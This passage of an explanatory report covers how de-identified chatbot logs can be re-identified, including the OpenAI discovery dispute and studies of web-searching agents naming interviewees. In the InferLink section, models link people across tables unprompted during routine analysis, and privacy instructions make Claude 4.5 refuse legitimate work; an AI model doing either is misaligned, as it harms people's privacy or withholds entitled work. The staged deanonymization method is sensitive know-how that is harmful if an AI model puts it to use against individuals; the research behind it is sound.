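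These rates don't apply to ordinary users, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them easy to single out, and many chats contain neither a date of birth nor five such facts. A match on indirect identifiers is also only a statistical estimate, made without the second source an attacker would need. The test is therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many users a leak would expose.

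*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Privacy Filter on a Malaysian version of the test. In Malaysian English, the attacker re-identified 18% of people when details were in standard form and 59% when they were in unusual form. In Bahasa Malaysia, the rates were 42% and 83%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model given masking instructions, the rates for details in unusual form were considerably lower, at 24% to 37% depending on the language and instructions.

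"Perfect masking" is also hard to define, because people disagree about what a tool should remove. For *RedactionBench* (2026), Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues labelled 200 documents by hand and asked 85 people to mask a sample of them. The participants agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of details that should always be removed and 94.1% of text that should stay, but agreement fell to 47.7% for details whose sensitivity depends on context. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) had already argued that nobody can write a general rule for removing private information from free text, because whether something is private depends on facts outside the text. If that is right, better classifiers will help remove names and phone numbers but can't determine what else to remove.

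### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also reword a passage, replacing "nurse" with "healthcare worker" or deleting the mention of the twin sister. This can remove indirect identifiers or make them less specific while keeping the text readable. It can also change the author's style, which can hinder attacks that match texts by style. However, rewording takes more computing power than running a small classifier, and the model may change the meaning.

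In the most thorough version, one model guesses facts about the author, another rewrites the text to block those guesses, and the process repeats. In RAT-Bench, this method brought the re-identification rate down to 2% for details in standard form, but only when Krčo and colleagues specified which kinds of details to remove. With the general list that Presidio uses, the rate was 56%, higher than Presidio's own rate. A provider doesn't know in advance which details in its users' chats will turn out to be identifying, so it probably couldn't achieve the 2% rate in practice.

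*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on WildChat conversations and on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The researchers split each original text into short factual claims and gave an attacker three of them, reworded, to represent what an acquaintance might know. The attacker used them to search the cleaned dataset for the matching record. The researchers then measured how much of the original information the attacker could learn from the record it found. They ran the same test on uncleaned conversations.

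| Treatment of WildChat | Correct record found | Information still available | Mix of topics preserved (1 = fully) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Azure masking | 82% | 74% | 0.96 |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 74% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Repeated rewriting | 65% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Synthetic text | Not applicable | 17% | 0.63 |

Azure also left 74% of the information available in the medical texts, which Xin and colleagues present as a failure to protect it. Even untouched text scored only 85%, so masking removed little of what the attacker could learn. But much of the remaining information was about symptoms and test results, which a medical dataset is supposed to keep. More worrying, an attacker who knew three ordinary facts about a WildChat user could find that person's masked conversation 82% of the time. Repeated rewriting lowered this to 65%, which is still far from anonymous.

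### Replacement by synthetic text

A provider can also train a model on real conversations, have it write synthetic ones, and use only those from then on. The synthetic chats don't have to correspond to particular users, so there may be no record of the nurse to find. OpenAI said in its 2025 information sheet that it increasingly uses its own models to generate training data, partly for privacy, but it didn't say how far this replaces users' chats.

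In the study by Xin and colleagues, synthetic text left 17% of the information in WildChat available, far less than any form of masking or rewriting. For the medical texts the figure was 48%, no better than repeated rewriting. The researchers had generated a new patient description for each exam question, which kept the medical texts useful but also close to the originals. Synthetic text doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model that generates it can memorise the originals. Adding differential privacy reduced the leakage but made the text much less coherent. Xin and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A current model would write better text but might also memorise more of the originals.

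Synthetic chats are less useful in another way. The synthetic versions of WildChat had a noticeably different mix of topics from the real conversations (last column of the table). Providers want real chats partly because they contain requests that nobody would think to invent, and a model trained to produce typical conversations may well leave out such requests.

### How much text can a provider afford to lose?

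Removing more text doesn't always improve privacy. In Bahasa Malaysia, Presidio changed the transcripts so much that their overlap with the originals fell to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet Chew and colleagues' attacker still re-identified 40% of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the overlap at 0.77 or higher, and the attacker re-identified fewer than 30%. A better tool can therefore give both more privacy and more useful transcripts than a crude one.

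Many chats also contain personal details that the task doesn't need. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) sorted details in WildChat prompts by whether a model could do without them, could work with a vaguer version or needed them as written. The model could do without 135 of 152 names and 30 of 37 occupations, but only 3 of 6 pieces of health information. The health sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible. The nurse's chatbot could improve her letter without her name, but it couldn't answer her question about side effects without knowing the drug. The study looked at which details a model needs to answer a prompt, and training on the prompt may require different ones.

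In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each talk to one of twelve chatbots, nine of which the team had designed to draw out personal details. The participants had agreed that the team might publish anonymised dialogues. Addresses were easy to replace with placeholders, but the researchers found it very hard to remove details that identified people only in context. They give an invented example of somebody who finished a PhD in 2015, became an assistant professor in 2018, started a popular online course in 2020 and moved to a company in early 2023. Even with the university, course topic and company masked, a careful search of LinkedIn might still find that person. The team decided not to publish the dialogues.

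## What happened when de-identified ChatGPT logs were shown to outsiders?

Zhan and colleagues could withhold their dialogues when masking wasn't enough. OpenAI no longer had that choice after a court ordered it in November 2025 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to lawyers for *The New York Times* and other publishers. The company has also had hundreds of contractors read users' chats to help improve its models. In both cases, OpenAI says it tried to remove identifying details first.

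### The order for 20 million conversations

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs to see how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI said it couldn't search its older logs because they were compressed, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. In a brief of 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million.

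The parties then disputed how much of the sample the publishers would see. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, were likely to qualify. They wanted all 20 million, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, agreed in early November. On 2 December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had still not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order, which limits what the recipients may do with the data.

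District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court refused to let a regulator have thousands of wiretapped conversations regardless of their relevance. According to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than that of the people wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of its business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

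The users thus had three safeguards: a smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order, which provided much of the protection. OpenAI told users in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the chats, and that these people could not make the chats public outside the court process. The company later added that its access controls would stop the Times from copying or printing chats that weren't directly relevant. Wang therefore never had to decide whether masking alone would protect users if a stranger read the chats.

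The smaller sample was unlikely to include any given chat, but it could well include at least one from a frequent user. If OpenAI's logs for the period held 20 billion conversations (the publishers refer to "tens of billions" of compressed logs), a random sample of 20 million would include one in 1,000, and a user with about 700 chats would have an even chance of having at least one in the sample. But such a sample would rarely include many chats by the same person, which makes it much harder to combine clues across conversations the way the *Times* reporters did with AOL's search logs.

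Wang also pointed to a copyright suit in California in which Anthropic had agreed to hand over 5 million exchanges between users and its chatbot. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter of 14 November that Anthropic had volunteered them, so the judge there never had to rule on whether to compel it. Anthropic's exchanges were also single prompts with their answers, whereas OpenAI had to provide whole conversations, which can reveal more because a user may mention her job in the first message and her town in the tenth.

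In the same suit, Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI publicly fought the order and says it has since restored users' control over their chats. The publishers accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete logs despite the order, and say it had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample because they were gone. If so, deletion removed chats at least from the logs OpenAI used for the sample.

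### OpenAI's case against its own de-identification

In its November brief, OpenAI argued that its own de-identification wasn't good enough, calling de-identification "insufficient on its own to guarantee anonymity" because the data might still be traceable to individuals. It cited the AOL case as an example, noting that the reporters who identified Thelma Arnold worked for the *Times*.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's privacy policy if "no longer identifies you" means that nobody could work out who the user is. The brief is consistent with a weaker reading, that the company removes only names, contact details and similar information.

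OpenAI also argues that the logs are sensitive even if nobody is identified. According to the brief, the process is designed to remove personally identifiable information, but "de-identification does not eliminate concerns about the sensitivity of data". People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. A lawyer who reads one of those letters with the identifying details masked is still reading private correspondence, even if he never learns who wrote it.

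OpenAI described the process to its users in broader terms. Its November post said it would also scrub "passwords or other sensitive information", and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes a process intended to remove or mask identifying details "and other private information". The brief's warning about how sensitive the remaining text would be suggests that the process would not remove details such as an illness or a divorce, though a user might take OpenAI's wording to cover them.

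When it filed the brief, OpenAI had an obvious interest in making de-identification look weak. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for privacy "simply a pretext". Wang was also suspicious and asked why OpenAI had gone to the expense of de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it had never intended to hand them all over. Still, the brief's argument is consistent with research on masked text and with OpenAI's own warning that its Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool.

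In its brief, OpenAI cited a law review article from 2010 and a data release from 2006, but no measurements from its own data. It held both the original conversations and the de-identified copies, so it could have masked a few thousand chats, counted the identifiers that survived, and tried to work out who wrote the chats. Its plans also left little time to check the results by hand. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying the whole sample of 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at 20% of his time, or three to four working days in total.

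### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, while Stein was still considering its appeal. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or about 950 per conversation. An ordinary chat doesn't contain 950 identifiers, so the tool must have removed a lot of harmless text, unless it counted small fragments separately.

At a hearing on 15 January, Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). According to the transcript quoted in the article, she said OpenAI had taken an AI redaction tool and added further layers "to the point that the data is unusable". The publishers later centred their complaint on the word "unusable". OpenAI had described its redactions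 as "intentionally robust".

OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say that many redactions remain, including some that hide the publishers' own names and web domains, and that this has hampered their searches. Masking tools are known to make this kind of mistake, because a newspaper's web address can look much like a private one and a reporter's name looks like any other name. These names and addresses may be the most useful words in a conversation for someone trying to find copied articles.

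By the end of this dispute, the court, OpenAI and the publishers had all judged the de-identification, but on different questions.

| Who | When | What they were judging | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Wang | November and December 2025 | De-identification combined with the protective order | Enough to protect users |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | De-identification by itself | Not enough to guarantee anonymity |
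| Judge Wang | January 2026 | The redactions OpenAI had actually made | So heavy that the data was unusable |
| News Plaintiffs | July 2026 | The first version and the lighter one | Both too heavy |

Wang's two decisions are consistent, because she accepted de-identification before she had seen the result, and the version she rejected had extra layers. The publishers' and OpenAI's complaints are also compatible. The publishers objected that the masking removed text that wasn't identifying (low precision), while OpenAI warned that it could miss text that was (low recall). Neither side reported a figure for precision or recall.

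The chats OpenAI trains on probably contain much more of what users wrote than the heavily redacted December sample did. In a lawsuit, a company loses nothing by deleting too much until the judge objects, and it may gain if its opponents find less evidence. But redacting training data that heavily would hurt the company's own models, which would learn very little from text with a thousand redactions per conversation.

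### The 78 million conversations

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they call two years of obstruction. As part of their case, they say that by June 2023 OpenAI had gathered a separate set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details from them. OpenAI used them in an internal project called Giraffe, which dealt with the risk of its models repeating copyrighted text. A second set held 10 million conversations. The publishers say OpenAI had tools to search these sets while it was telling the court that searching its logs would take months of work and a custom-built system.

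The publishers base this mostly on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee whose sworn statements they say misled the court. Outsiders can't check much of it because most of his testimony is blacked out in the public court papers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. But neither side seems to dispute that the 78 million conversations exist. In correspondence that the publishers quote, OpenAI identified the set and said it had been available to them since April 2025, on a machine set up for inspecting training data. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI hid it.

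If OpenAI's answer is correct, the publishers' experts could have examined 78 million de-identified conversations throughout the months in which OpenAI was fighting to keep 20 million from them. The publishers say they didn't know the set was there, and suggest that OpenAI either included it by accident or buried it.

In February 2026 OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the company was withholding the set because data had to go through a de-identification process before it could go to an outside party. The publishers see a contradiction, since Monaco later testified that OpenAI had already de-identified the conversations. A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI applies one standard to data for its own engineers and a stricter one to data for outsiders. That would be sensible, because outsiders may know different things and have different motives. But it would also mean that "de-identified"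 has at least two meanings inside OpenAI, and users who read the word in the privacy policy can't tell which one applies to their chats.

The set is also rare evidence of how long de-identified chats can last. OpenAI had gathered these chats by June 2023 and still had them in May 2026. This is partly because of the lawsuit, since a company being sued must preserve relevant evidence, and it isn't clear how long OpenAI would otherwise have kept them. OpenAI's current policy has an exception for de-identified chats, so it could keep such copies even after users deleted the originals. If the publishers are right about its search tools, however, it could probably find those copies on request.

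The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to accept as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their articles, and to make OpenAI pay their legal costs. OpenAI filed its answer in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on providing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that OpenAI called the disputed conduct routine for a heavily contested case.

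There is no sign yet of a decision on the motion. OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on it, but it doesn't list the motion either. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the larger question of whether OpenAI was entitled to use the articles was also still open in early November, when the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). Wang's criticism of the redactions is documented, but the claim that OpenAI deliberately concealed the 78 million conversations remains an allegation.

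### Project Lily

The lawyers in the copyright case mostly searched the logs by computer and will never read more than a tiny fraction of them, whereas OpenAI's contractors read chats one at a time. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers to real users. He had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations, and part of their job was to teach ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

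In its reported response, OpenAI doesn't dispute the central facts. The contractors don't see usernames, and the company says it tries to remove personal information before a chat reaches them, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Citing the leaked documents and prompts, Cox writes that the chats sometimes included sensitive personal information. A person who works with the prompts told him that users probably had no idea contractors were analysing their conversations.

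Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that none of this involved a leak of user data to hackers or a failure of access controls. People have long rated chatbots' answers as a standard part of training, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The new information in the report is the scale of OpenAI's programme and the company's admission about its masking. The admission matters because it concerns real conversations, whereas the published error rates for Privacy Filter come from benchmarks.

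The admission is vague, though. OpenAI didn't say how often details get through, and "sensitive" could mean two different things. If a contractor saw a user's full name and address, the masking failed and OpenAI needs better tools. But if the contractor read about an anonymous user's miscarriage or debts, the masking may have worked as designed, since OpenAI had told the court that de-identification leaves such things in. Better tools won't solve that problem, because a company that wants people to judge its chatbot's advice on debts has to show them conversations about debts.

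A court can punish a lawyer who misuses evidence covered by its protective order, and Wang heard from both sides before deciding what the publishers could see. Only OpenAI's own rules protected the users whose chats went to contractors, and no judge compared the masked text with the originals or asked whether fewer chats would be enough. But a contractor who rates answers all day has little reason to find out who wrote the questions.

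Neither Project Lily nor the lawsuit has settled whether a contractor could work out who wrote a masked chat. In court, OpenAI argued from old cases that re-identification was possible, and Wang ruled that OpenAI had not shown a risk to its users. Nobody gave an investigator a set of masked chats and counted how many of the writers he could name. He may well be unable to name the writers of most chats, because they contain a request for a recipe or a few lines of code. The hypothetical nurse's letter may be easier to trace, because a contractor could search online for the details that masking leaves in it.

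## Can a stranger work out who wrote a de-identified conversation?

In early 2026, three research teams gave AI agents text without names and asked them to identify who wrote it. An agent here is a language model that can search the web, read the results and decide what to search for next. The agents identified some of the people, usually for a few dollars each or less. The success rate depended heavily on who wrote the text and which attempts the researchers counted.

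### Interviews with 125 scientists

All three teams used a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic (2025) published on 4 December 2025. Anthropic had recruited professionals, including 125 scientists, through websites for paid online tasks, and its Claude model interviewed each one for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work. Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts.

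The transcripts are real conversations in which a chatbot interviewed scientists. It opened by asking them to describe a recent project from the initial idea to the final output. Scientists publish finished projects under their own names, so their answers were unusually easy to look up.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first used a language model to pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24 of the 125. An agent then searched the web for the publication behind each interview and rated its candidates from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Seven interviews received a "very high" match. Li checked all seven against the publications by hand and accepted six. The paper behind the seventh was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four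 minutes.

Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee. A thesis has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview also reveals who did what. Li also didn't ask the scientists whether her matches were right. She relied on detailed agreement between the interview and the publication about methods, timelines and the make-up of the team, which is strong evidence but not confirmation.

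The scientists said things in the interviews that they might not want colleagues to read. Some doubted their own technical skills, some criticised collaborators, and some described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11, and the team judged nine correct and two wrong because details in the transcripts contradicted those two. In the other 22 cases, the agent refused or found nobody. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used their own agent and confirmed six identifications. None of the teams published the names, so nobody can tell how far the six, nine and six identifications overlap. All three results come from the same 125 people, so they support each other less than they seem to.

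### A courtesy or a safeguard?

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down, at least for a while, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company changed the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

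A spokesperson made the same argument in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, adding that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

Li objects that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full consent process, and that participants could reasonably have expected anonymity. The chatbot told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept to the literal meaning of this by not attaching names to the answers, but many people would take it to mean more. The line comes from the workforce interviews, though, so it doesn't show what the six scientists were told.

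Anthropic's advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow. In several of the interviews Li matched, the scientist revealed the project gradually in answers to follow-up questions, and only the combined details pointed to one publication.

Anthropic could not use the same defence for its later interviews. It tells participants in sessions since 23 March 2026 that it may publish their "de-identified responses", depending on the choices they make during the session. Participants who agree are relying on the de-identification, as are ordinary chatbot users, who never agreed to have their raw chats published.

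### Six of 24, or six of 125?

Li identified 25% of the scientists whose interviews she tried, or 4.8% of all the scientists. The 25% figure applies to scientists who discuss their published work with a chatbot. Somebody releasing a dataset needs something closer to the 4.8% figure, but that is a minimum, because another method might identify some of the 101 scientists Li left out.

Two later studies from Li's group covered all 1,250 interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, found 53 that an agent could trace to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used a stricter test. Their first pass produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business. The researchers then repeated the search up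 to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, which left 43 interviews. Repeating the search removes lucky guesses, but the agent could still make the same mistake in three runs.

| Study | Interviews in the set | Interviews tried | Judged identified | Share of attempts | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 125 (scientists) | 24 | 6 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 (scientists) | 33 | 9 | 27% | 7.2% |
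| Ko and colleagues | 125 (scientists) | Not stated | 6 | Unknown | 4.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,250 (all) | 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 (all) | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

### A test with known answers

A researcher who starts with people whose names she already knows doesn't have to judge matches by hand. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The team summarised each user's posts, removed names, account handles and web addresses, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%). It named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to guess in the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

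The same approach did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics, with a precision of 72%, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs in a forum about software careers, with a precision of 90%. The researchers think the second group was harder to identify because many of its members discussed software in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects.

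An agent's success also depends on its search engine, which makes it hard to tell why an attempt worked. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method whose stages they could test separately. It worked in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

In the first stage, *extract*, a language model condenses everything a user has posted into a short biography. The second stage, *search*, turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing embeddings takes little compute, so the attacker can check one LinkedIn profile against all 89,000 accounts and keep the 100 closest.

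In the third stage, *reason*, a cheap language model reads those 100 accounts and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then compares the chosen account with the LinkedIn profile. In the last stage, *calibrate*, the attacker uses the stronger model's confidence score to decide which matches to accept. With a higher cut-off, the attacker names fewer people but also makes fewer mistakes.

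With the cut-off set for 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the people, compared with 4.4% without the reasoning stage and 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix attack. The comparison with the Netflix attack is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages and cities, which discarded most of the text. Its low score shows that it doesn't suit free text, but doesn't mean it was weak at matching film ratings.

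The 45.1% figure is also less reliable than it looks. When the team tested different pool sizes, recall at the same precision was 33.0% with all 89,000 accounts. At 99% precision, the attacker can make only about four wrong matches for 445 correct ones, so one or two confident errors can change recall a lot.

### More candidates, and people who aren't there

Recall falls as the attacker searches more accounts, because more of them resemble the right one. Lermen and colleagues measured this decline at 90% precision for pools of up to 89,000 accounts and extrapolated it to larger pools.

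| Accounts to search | Recall with the reasoning stage | Recall with search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

With the reasoning stage, a pool ten times as large lowers the attacker's success rate by about nine percentage points. The last two rows are rough guesses because they extend the trend far beyond the data.

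The people in these tests were easier to find than most because they had linked their accounts to their real names and weren't trying to hide. The researchers removed details that directly identified them, but kept employers, universities, colleagues' names and local businesses. The models may also have seen Hacker News posts during training. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other people's profiles, because a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them.

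Even if that's right, the attacker's *precision* may not carry over, because every person in the test had an account to find. Suppose an attacker correctly names 45% of the authors who can be found, and gives a wrong name for 0.5% of all the chats he tries. If he tries 10,000 chats and every author can be found, he gets 4,500 right and 50 wrong, a precision of 99%. If only 100 of the authors can be found, he gets 45 right and 50 wrong, so more than half of the names he gives are wrong, and he can't easily tell which.

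An attacker can make fewer wrong guesses by accepting only the best matches. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit accounts that they had split into an earlier and a later half. They estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find about 9% of those matches with 90% of his guesses correct. But that level of accuracy allows only about one wrong guess per million accounts without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts, which is far too few to measure such a low error rate.

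### Film ratings, search logs and one ChatGPT user

Ko and colleagues first repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave the agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with half the scores off by a star and the dates off by up to 21 days. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, though Claude's results varied widely between runs. The original method was right 56.0% of the time when it tolerated dates up to 14 days off, and 60.2% with a tolerance of 21 days, which is the fairer comparison. With eight ratings, both agents and the original method were right at least 97% of the time.

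Ko and colleagues gave the agents only general instructions in ordinary language, so the result shows that an attacker no longer has to design an algorithm. But the pools were tiny compared with the full Netflix dataset, so it doesn't show that agents could attack the whole dataset better.

The researchers also returned to AOL's search logs and selected 40 long search histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. They left out people who had searched for their own names. An agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

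The team's benchmark, InferLink, tests whether agents link people's records when nobody has asked them to. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one of which is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of tables and combined each pair with three requests, making 180 cases. The requests were to do an ordinary business analysis, to find anybody who appeared in both tables, and to find a particular customer.

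When asked only for an analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of clue. GPT-5 did so in at most 25% of those cases, but in 80% to 90% when asked to find anyone who was in both tables. Instructions to protect privacy cut the rate to 7% or less for both models. They also made Claude 4.5 refuse legitimate work, and its task-completion score on requests that named a customer fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

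Matching ten rows against ten others is easy, so InferLink is weak evidence about identifying people in a large dataset. It is more useful for showing that linking can happen by accident. If a provider's analyst gives an agent both account records and de-identified logs, the agent may link them while answering a harmless question.

Ko and colleagues' last test most closely resembles a stranger reading masked chats. They had 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from an internal group of at most 12 people. A language model selected 30 conversations relevant to privacy, leaving out those mostly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named one member of the group. The researchers could check this because they knew who was in the group.

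The agent combined the person's affiliation, rough location, role and research topic, then used the timing of events in the chats to choose between the remaining candidates. This one case shows that masked chats can lead to a name, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of the risk to ChatGPT users, whether the success is counted as one in 30 conversations, one in 1,916 sessions or one in at most 12 people. The agent also had the advantage of seeing the conversations together, which someone with a single de-linked chat would not have.

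### Newer models

The agents in these three studies ran on models from 2025, or the researchers didn't name the models. Wen and Li have since tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which came out in July 2026. So that they could check the answers, they chose 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on a Reddit forum where users take questions. They had a model use public web pages to write an invented interview for each person, imitating Anthropic's interviews. Human judges couldn't tell the invented interviews from real ones.

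The five best set-ups each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of them used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a provider can block such requests on its own service but not elsewhere. The five took between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview. A version of GPT-5.6 Terra that skipped lengthy reasoning took 13 seconds and still identified 38.9%.

Three of the models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, because those people appeared in the models' training data. The people were unusually well known. Many were journalists, film-makers, company founders or professors, and Wen and Li warn against using their results to estimate the risk to the general population. The invented interviews may also follow the public web pages more closely than a real person's answers would.

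Progress since 2025 looks fast but is hard to measure. On 143 of the interviews, each solved by at least one model, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra named 95%. But a "mini" model is a poor guide to what the best models could do in 2025. For the real interviews, Wen and Li used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for most of the work, so their figure of 3.4% doesn't show what the newest models could find, and stronger models have come out since.

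Newer models' confidence ratings are also a better guide to which of their guesses are correct. Of all the names suggested by the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% were correct, so an attacker who acted on every name would usually identify the wrong person. Among the names that the models marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without extra work by keeping only the high-confidence names.

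### From interviews to ordinary chats

Masking names protects chats from such agents about as poorly as it protects interviews. When Li and colleagues ran Presidio on their 53 traceable interviews, agents still identified 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. Rewording worked much better. The researchers had a model with web search look for details that could identify each person, then had those passages reworded. Agents then identified at most seven of the 53, but the rewording removed about a quarter of the information a researcher might want from the interviews. The gap between the two methods is convincing, but the exact counts are less so, because web searches vary between runs and some people would have escaped a second search even without masking.

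The success rates are much harder to carry over. There is no good basis for applying Wen and Li's 3.4% to the 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the *New York Times* case, which would give 680,000 identifiable conversations. Anthropic's chatbot asked people about their work throughout the interview, while many chats contain little about the user. Chats also tend to be much shorter than these interviews. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) puts the median WildChat conversation at 45 words, evidently counting only what the user typed. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, which they compared with the real ones for length, the interviewee contributes about 800 words.

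Users are much easier to identify when there is more text to compare. When Lermen and colleagues linked film fans' accounts across Reddit forums at 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The subject of a conversation also matters, because an agent needs a public page with matching details. In Wen and Li's test, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors, even though actors are about as public. A research topic may be specific to one professor, while a film has a large cast. A conversation about a divorce or a rash usually has no matching page on the web. Users are more exposed if they write about their work or paste in text that they later publish. Li cites earlier research that matched ChatGPT logs with published articles containing text from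 the chatbot.

Cost gives some protection to people whom nobody is looking for. At $0.50 per attempt, trying all 20 million conversations would cost $10 million, and most of that would be spent on conversations that identify no one. But an attacker can first have a cheap model pick out the promising ones, as Li did. If that leaves one conversation in 1,000, the remaining 20,000 attempts would cost $10,000, plus the cost of the sorting.

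Finding one particular person's chats is easier than identifying every author. An ex-husband with a leaked set of chats can start from what he knows about his former wife and search for a chat that fits, much as Lermen and colleagues started from a LinkedIn profile and searched for that person's account. He may also know things about her that no web page mentions.

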